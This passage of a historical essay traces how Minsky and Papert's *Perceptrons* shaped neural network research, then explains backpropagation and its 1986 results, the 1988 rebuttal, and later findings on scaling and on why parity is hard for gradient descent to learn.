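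Whether Minsky or Papert ever talked an official out of supporting Rosenblatt is a separate question. Denicoff and Yovits, who were in a position to know, gave other reasons for his failure. MIT's influence may have been less direct than the popular story suggests, since an agency that has already chosen its centres, and takes its idea of promising research from them, can turn other people away without being persuaded by a book. Michael Arbib, who worked on theories of the brain throughout the period, held a similar view. Liu quotes him as saying that the book did not kill neural networks, because funding priorities and fashions in computer science had already moved to symbolic methods by the time it came out.

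### How the field read the book

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, asked why so many people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. That conclusion did not necessarily follow from the theorems, since researchers with different aims could read them differently, as Block did in his review. Olazaran argued that the hostile reading became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a discipline, with its own funding and authorities, and needed to justify its position.

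On this account, the book ended a dispute that the neural network side was already losing. Widrow's group and SRI could have responded to the book but had moved on to other work, and Rosenblatt was isolated. The lack of a rival then helped supporters of symbolic AI. In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" as part of their evidence that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

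This explains why readers took theorems about one layer of weights as a verdict on all neural networks better than it explains why people left the field. Widrow and Rosen said that they could not train two layers, not that they had lost an argument or run short of allies. A more favourable reading of the theorems would not have given them a way to train two layers.

Papert agreed that the field had misread the book, but blamed the culture of AI. He thought that AI researchers wanted a single mechanism to explain all intelligence, and so asked whether neural networks were good or bad, whereas he and Minsky had asked what the networks were good for. This made it "almost inevitable" that the field would take the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general, even though, by his count, more than half of it reports what perceptrons can do. He mocked the popular history by retelling it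 as Snow White. In his version, a jealous sister science sends him and Minsky, as the huntsman, to kill the princess, and they bring back a pig's heart as proof of her death.

Papert was right about the theorems, which prove much less than their reputation suggests. His reply is weaker as a defence of himself and Minsky, because they also guessed in the same book that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile". Twelve years later, Minsky was still taking credit for having stopped the research.

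### Whether the work would have continued without the book

Rosenblatt carried on, and his last large machine was Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. It filled a room and had four layers of units and 12,000 weights stored in magnetic cores. O'Brien remembered that Rosenblatt wanted it to see a mouse run past, hear it squeak, and say that it must be a mouse. But Liu notes that by the time the team completed Tobermory in 1967, simulations on digital computers had become faster than purpose-built perceptrons. Larger grants would therefore probably have helped Rosenblatt very little if he had spent them on a larger machine of the same kind.

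Denicoff was sceptical of such grants in general. He believed that any research programme produces 80 or 90% of its results within a few years, and he had often heard people say that one more year or one more million dollars would have made the difference.

Papert himself supplied an argument for the other side. He wrote that the demonstrations that helped revive neural networks in the 1980s ran on small computers, and that researchers could have done them in 1970 "with ease". If so, the field lacked a training method more than hardware, and with more people and money it would have had a better chance of finding one. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Either way, any harm the book did consists largely of research that nobody carried out, which there is no good way to measure.

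Research on neural networks continued in several countries. In Germany, Christoph von der Malsburg published a 1973 model of how a network of nerve cells could organise itself. He and David Willshaw later showed how the connections between two sheets of cells could arrange themselves so that neighbouring cells in one sheet connect to neighbouring cells in the other. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States studied associative memories, which recall a whole pattern from a part of it. Geoffrey Hinton worked on vision in Britain, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked on neural networks in Japan. Starting in 1976, Grossberg published a series of papers on networks that learn without a teacher. In his 1973 report on AI to the British research council, James Lighthill treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas.

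Neural network research continued in Europe and Japan, where researchers could read *Perceptrons* as easily as Americans could. This suggests that ARPA's concentration of funding on a few symbolic AI centres did more damage in the United States than the book's theorems did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because many of the researchers who continued were modelling brains or human memory, and the perceptron had lost its standing mainly among people trying to build intelligent machines.

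Neural network researchers were also scattered. David Rumelhart, a psychologist who later helped lead the revival, recalled that they worked in isolation and were almost invisible to the rest of AI and psychology. In 1979 Hinton and Anderson brought some of them together at a small meeting in La Jolla, California, because, as Anderson put it, people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it".

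## Multilayer networks: the 1969 judgement, the connectionist reply and the 1988 epilogue

The researchers who met at La Jolla still had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had written little about such networks in *Perceptrons*, and their famous judgement takes up one paragraph near the end. They listed the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity, learning theorem and simplicity as a parallel machine, and saw no reason to suppose that any would carry over to a version with many layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would prove "sterile", and they invited other researchers to explain why or show that they were wrong. They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines, or a profound reason why nobody could find one.

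O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, called this judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is harsh, since Minsky and Papert were offering a guess and invited others to refute it. But they gave little support for the guess, because having no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to multilayer networks is not a reason to expect those networks to fail. About twenty years later, Minsky told an interviewer that the book denies there is an efficient way to make multilayer networks learn, which is a stronger claim than the passage makes.

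Minsky and Papert did commit themselves to something close to that two years after the book. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they noted that nobody had found an attractive convergence theorem for perceptrons with n layers, and suspected that the difficulty was "fundamental". They thought there were probably no algorithms that could find solutions for such machines by successive local approximations, that is, by making one small improvement after another. They admitted that they could not prove this or even formulate it respectably. ARPA paid for part of the work and ONR monitored the contract, so they were giving this opinion to the two agencies that had mattered most to neural networks.

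Another statement by Minsky and Papert concerns the Gamba perceptron, a two-stage machine they had defined in the book's introduction. Each of its features may depend on the whole retina but must itself be a threshold unit that adds up weighted points, so in today's terms it is a network with one hidden layer. Harvey Cohen, who worked at the MIT laboratory from 1974, traced the statement to the 1971 report of Project MAC, which included their progress report. According to Cohen, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what such machines could compute, and that they believed a Gamba perceptron could do "little more than can a low order perceptron".

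Parity is a counterexample, because a network can compute it with one hidden unit for each point of the retina. The first unit fires when at least one point is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. If the output unit gives these hidden units weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the sum is 1 when the number of active points is odd and 0 when it is even. A retina of 20 points then needs 20 hidden units and no large weights, whereas a perceptron built from masks needs about a million features. But this shows only that suitable weights exist, and someone still had to find a way for a network to learn them.

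### How backpropagation works

Hidden units, which lie between the input and the output unit, are hard to train because the training examples give the correct answer only for the output unit. Backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error at the output.

It needs units that respond gradually. The output of Rosenblatt's units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect at all. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who published the method in 1986, replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. If the weighted sum coming into a unit is s, its output is

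o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The slope of this curve is o(1 − o), which is largest when the output o is 0.5 and close to zero when o is near 0 or 1.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network receives a pattern, and each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before.
2. For each output unit, with target t, the program computes an error signal δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).
3. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the error signal of every output unit by the weight of the connection leading there, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own slope.
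4. It changes every weight by η × δ × (the signal that came in through that connection), where δ belongs to the receiving unit and η is a small step size.

For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.6 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to an output unit, which gives 0.7 when it should give 1. The output unit's error signal is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.063 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.00756. With a step size of 0.5, the weight between them rises by 0.0189, and a weight leading into the hidden unit from an active input rises by 0.00378. Both changes bring the output closer to 1.

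The calculation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. It gives the gradient, which shows how to make a small change to all the weights that reduces the error fastest. Repeating such changes is called gradient descent. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also give the gradient, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for each step. Backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, which take about the same amount of computation.

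The idea of backpropagation was older than 1986. Rosenblatt had used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 for a procedure he could not support with a theory, and engineers in control theory had used similar calculations since the 1950s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out an equivalent method in the early 1970s. He recalled telling Minsky in 1970 or 1971 that neurons with graded outputs would get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and being told that this was "not very promising". Minsky also remembered the idea, and said he had thought it trivial and impractical. Werbos's thesis committee eventually accepted an application to political forecasting, and his 1974 thesis mentioned neural networks only in passing. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after the 1986 publication. David Parker and Yann LeCun reached similar methods independently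 in the mid-1980s.

Papert later told an interviewer that backpropagation had made no difference, because everybody already knew about hill-climbing, or improving a machine by small steps, and knew that one could build such systems. This is hard to reconcile with the 1971 report, in which he and Minsky suspected that no such method could find solutions for multilayer machines.

### What the 1986 networks learned

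Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams chose several of their test problems with *Perceptrons* in mind. In each of these three experiments the network saw every possible input pattern repeatedly.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Passes through all patterns | Total presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 558 | 2,232 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 2,825 | 45,200 |
| Mirror symmetry | 6 | 2 | 1,425 | 91,200 |

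The exclusive-or network also had direct connections from the inputs to the output, without which one hidden unit would not be enough. The parity network learned the counting scheme described above for the Gamba perceptron. Its hidden units came on one after another as the number of active inputs rose, and their weights to the output alternated in sign.

The symmetry network was trained to detect whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. For each hidden unit, it learned weights of equal size and opposite sign for the two members of each mirror pair, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row add up to zero. The weights of the three pairs were roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so no combination of mismatches could cancel out. One hidden unit turned on when the total was positive, and the other when it was negative. The output unit signalled symmetry if both were off.

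The main achievement was that the network did all this without being programmed to. Rosenblatt had wired his features at random, and Minsky and Papert had thought a designer should match them to the task, but backpropagation let the network construct its own. Rumelhart and his colleagues acknowledged that backpropagation could get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse even though a better setting exists elsewhere. But they reported that it found solutions "in virtually every case", and concluded that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced".

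They were right to reject the pessimism, at least for these problems. Their results also count directly against the suspicion of 1971, since gradient descent, a method of successive local approximation, did find solutions. They did not provide the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. Rosenblatt's rule always succeeds if suitable weights exist, whereas backpropagation can fail even then.

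Part of that theorem came in 2018, when Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent will fit the training examples perfectly if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and starts from random weights. Their proof requires a width far beyond what anyone uses, though, and a perfect fit to the training examples doesn't guarantee correct answers to new ones.

The theorems about order still held. In the 1986 parity network, all four hidden units were connected to all four inputs, so the network had a feature that examines every point, as the parity theorem requires. It succeeded because it was not limited to the small, local features that Minsky and Papert had considered the point of a parallel machine.

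### The 1988 prologue and epilogue

Minsky and Papert answered in an expanded edition of the book, with a new prologue and epilogue but no new theorems. They held that little of significance had changed since 1969. In their account, research on perceptrons had slowed in the 1970s because of its own technical problems. Nobody had found a better way than Rosenblatt's to assign credit and blame to the parts of a learning machine, and perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that many problems require.

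Minsky and Papert's treatment of backpropagation fits this view. They described it as merely a particular way to compute a gradient, and complained that connectionists had mistaken it for a new kind of learning that escaped the limits of hill-climbing. They wrote that in the early days of cybernetics everyone understood that hill-climbing works on easy problems and almost always becomes impractical on larger ones. Their description is mathematically fair, but "merely" undersells backpropagation, because researchers in the 1960s had lacked an efficient way to compute the gradient.

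The objection about scale was stronger. The parity network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn a function with only 16 possible inputs. "Is this a good result or a bad result?" Minsky and Papert asked, and replied that nobody could tell without knowing why it took so many. Papert likewise asked "Smart or stupid?" about the 2,232 presentations needed for exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert had warned in 1969 against experiments that ignore the limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up". In 1988 nobody had a theory to predict how many presentations a larger network would need.

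Minsky and Papert expected gradient descent to fail on large problems because it would get stuck in local minima, need enormous weights, and converge too slowly. The symmetry network gives some support to the second worry. If each additional pair of inputs doubles the largest weight, a row with 20 pairs needs weights that differ by a factor of more than half a million. But the weights grow this much because the network has only two hidden units. With two hidden units for each pair, one for each way the pair can mismatch, all the weights can stay small.

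Minsky and Papert also claimed that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness. Their own laboratory had produced evidence against a general claim of this kind. Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) describes a method by Terry Beyer for a retina in which every square contains a small automaton that communicates only with its four neighbours. The automata shrink every piece of the figure towards one corner until it becomes a single point and vanishes, and the machine checks whether this happens more than once. On a retina of 100 × 100 points, this takes little more than 200 steps. A multilayer network can imitate the method with a few layers for each step and only local connections for each unit. The claim could still hold for networks of reasonable size whose number of layers stays fixed while the retina grows.

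The epilogue's most ambitious argument was that no single, uniform network could be intelligent. Minsky had recently set out his theory of the society of mind, in which intelligence consists of many small processes, each with its own method. On this view, large problems break down into small ones, some of which suit a perceptron and others a symbolic program, and any uniform machine will fail at most of them. Toy problems are then reasonable to study, but success on one is no evidence of success on the rest.

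This argument also drew on earlier work by Minsky and Papert, who in 1971 had called the adjustment of weights "terminal learning" because it produces only a list of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Other parts of a mind cannot inspect such a list, compare it with another or build on it. They wrote that such a system could learn some things but could not "learn to learn better".

### How the reviewers replied

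The 1988 criticism did not have the same effect as the 1969 criticism. By 1988 many researchers were using backpropagation, and some of their networks were no longer tiny. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained NETtalk, a network with about 18,000 weights, to pronounce English text. It reached 95% accuracy on the words it trained on and 78% on a passage it had not seen. The commercial program DECtalk performed better, but its rules had taken years to write, while NETtalk was developed in a summer.

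In his 1989 review, *No Harm Intended*, the connectionist Jordan Pollack noted that the field had mistaken a small proof, that local detectors cannot detect a global property such as parity, for a rather successful attempt to bury the whole approach. Papert blamed the culture of AI for this misreading. The 1971 report weakens that defence, because in it he and Minsky themselves extended their pessimism to multilayer machines and told their funders so.

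Stephen Grossberg, whose 1989 response included the complaint about hostility at MIT, had also criticised backpropagation, arguing in 1987 that it could not be a model of the brain. The program works out a hidden unit's share of the error using the weights of the connections that lead forward from it. A nerve fibre carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second pathway for the errors, with an exact copy of every weight, and Grossberg saw no plausible way for the weights to be copied there. This is a serious objection to backpropagation as a model of the brain, but it does not affect whether a computer can use it, and Rumelhart and his colleagues had not claimed to model real brains.

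Léon Bottou, a machine learning specialist, had the advantage of writing after networks with many layers had succeeded. In his foreword to the 2017 reprint, he praised the book's rigour and technique, and observed that they don't make the perceptron look very good. Bottou (2015), in the talk *Perceptrons Revisited*, had already reread the book for its implications for the new wave of neural networks. He stressed that the perceptron belongs to cybernetics and is a machine rather than an algorithm. He also asked how a learning system can build on the work of others, and later described this part of the talk as anticipating foundation models, the large networks that one group trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. This is relevant to the complaint about terminal learning, since a foundation model is a list of numbers that other people do build on.

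### The forecasts and today's networks

Minsky and Papert's forecast that gradient descent would perform worse as networks grew has proved wrong. As of 2026, networks with hundreds of billions of weights or more, trained with gradients from backpropagation, translate languages, write software and prove new theorems. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the network, the data and the computing power grow together.

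Local minima turned out to be a smaller obstacle than Minsky and Papert had feared. A setting of the weights is a local minimum only if no small change improves it, and in a network with millions of weights some small change usually does. Their worry about slow convergence was more accurate. Training a large language model takes trillions of words, far more than any person hears in a lifetime. Minsky conceded in his interview that the meaning of "efficient" had changed, since in the 1960s it meant a few thousand trials and by the time of the interview nobody minded a million. He had been right that learning would take a lot of computation, but had not allowed for how far the price of computing would fall.

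It is harder to say whether a uniform network can be intelligent. Most language models are transformers, networks that repeat the same kind of layer many times and combine information from different words. A single transformer can handle thousands of tasks that Minsky and Papert would have given to separate mechanisms. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that such a network can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights, so a list of numbers can support further learning after all. But many large models now contain specialised subnetworks, process each word with only a few of them, and use ordinary programs to do arithmetic or check proofs. This looks a little like a society of mind, although nobody designed a separate method for each subnetwork, and gradient descent trained them all together.

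### Why parity is still hard to learn

Minsky and Papert did better on parity, their favourite example. A network that must learn the parity of some of its n inputs, without being told which ones, has 2ⁿ possible subsets to choose from. Over random inputs, the parities of any two subsets are uncorrelated. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, the error is the squared difference between output and answer, and g(x) is how strongly the output responds to a change in one weight when the input is x. The correct answer then affects the gradient for that weight only through the average of g(x) × answer. The squares of these averages, summed over all 2ⁿ subsets, cannot exceed the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the square is therefore only about 1/2ⁿ of that, or one part in a billion for 30 inputs.

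The gradient thus points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, and rounding errors or random variation in the examples easily hide the difference. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah set out this argument in 2017, and it applies to networks of any size and number of layers. The difficulty comes from the learning method, since ordinary algebra can find the subset from little more than n examples if they contain no errors. If the subset has only a few members, there are far fewer candidates and gradient descent can succeed.

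The parity problem in *Perceptrons* covers all the points, so there is no hidden subset to find. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2025 that whether gradient descent learns this full parity depends on the starting weights. If each weight is randomly set to +1 or −1, gradient descent learns it efficiently, but if enough random noise is added to those weights, it fails. This sensitivity would have suited Minsky and Papert, who wanted to know, when they wrote the epilogue, which kinds of learning work on which problems and thought they would never find out from general claims about hill-climbing.

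Training on intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty of learning parity. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer needs a great many training steps to learn the parity of a hidden subset if it sees only the final answers. They then trained it to produce a chain of partial results, each the exclusive-or of two earlier values, which it computes in order, much as a serial computer does. When they supplied the correct partial results during training, a single update of the weights was enough.
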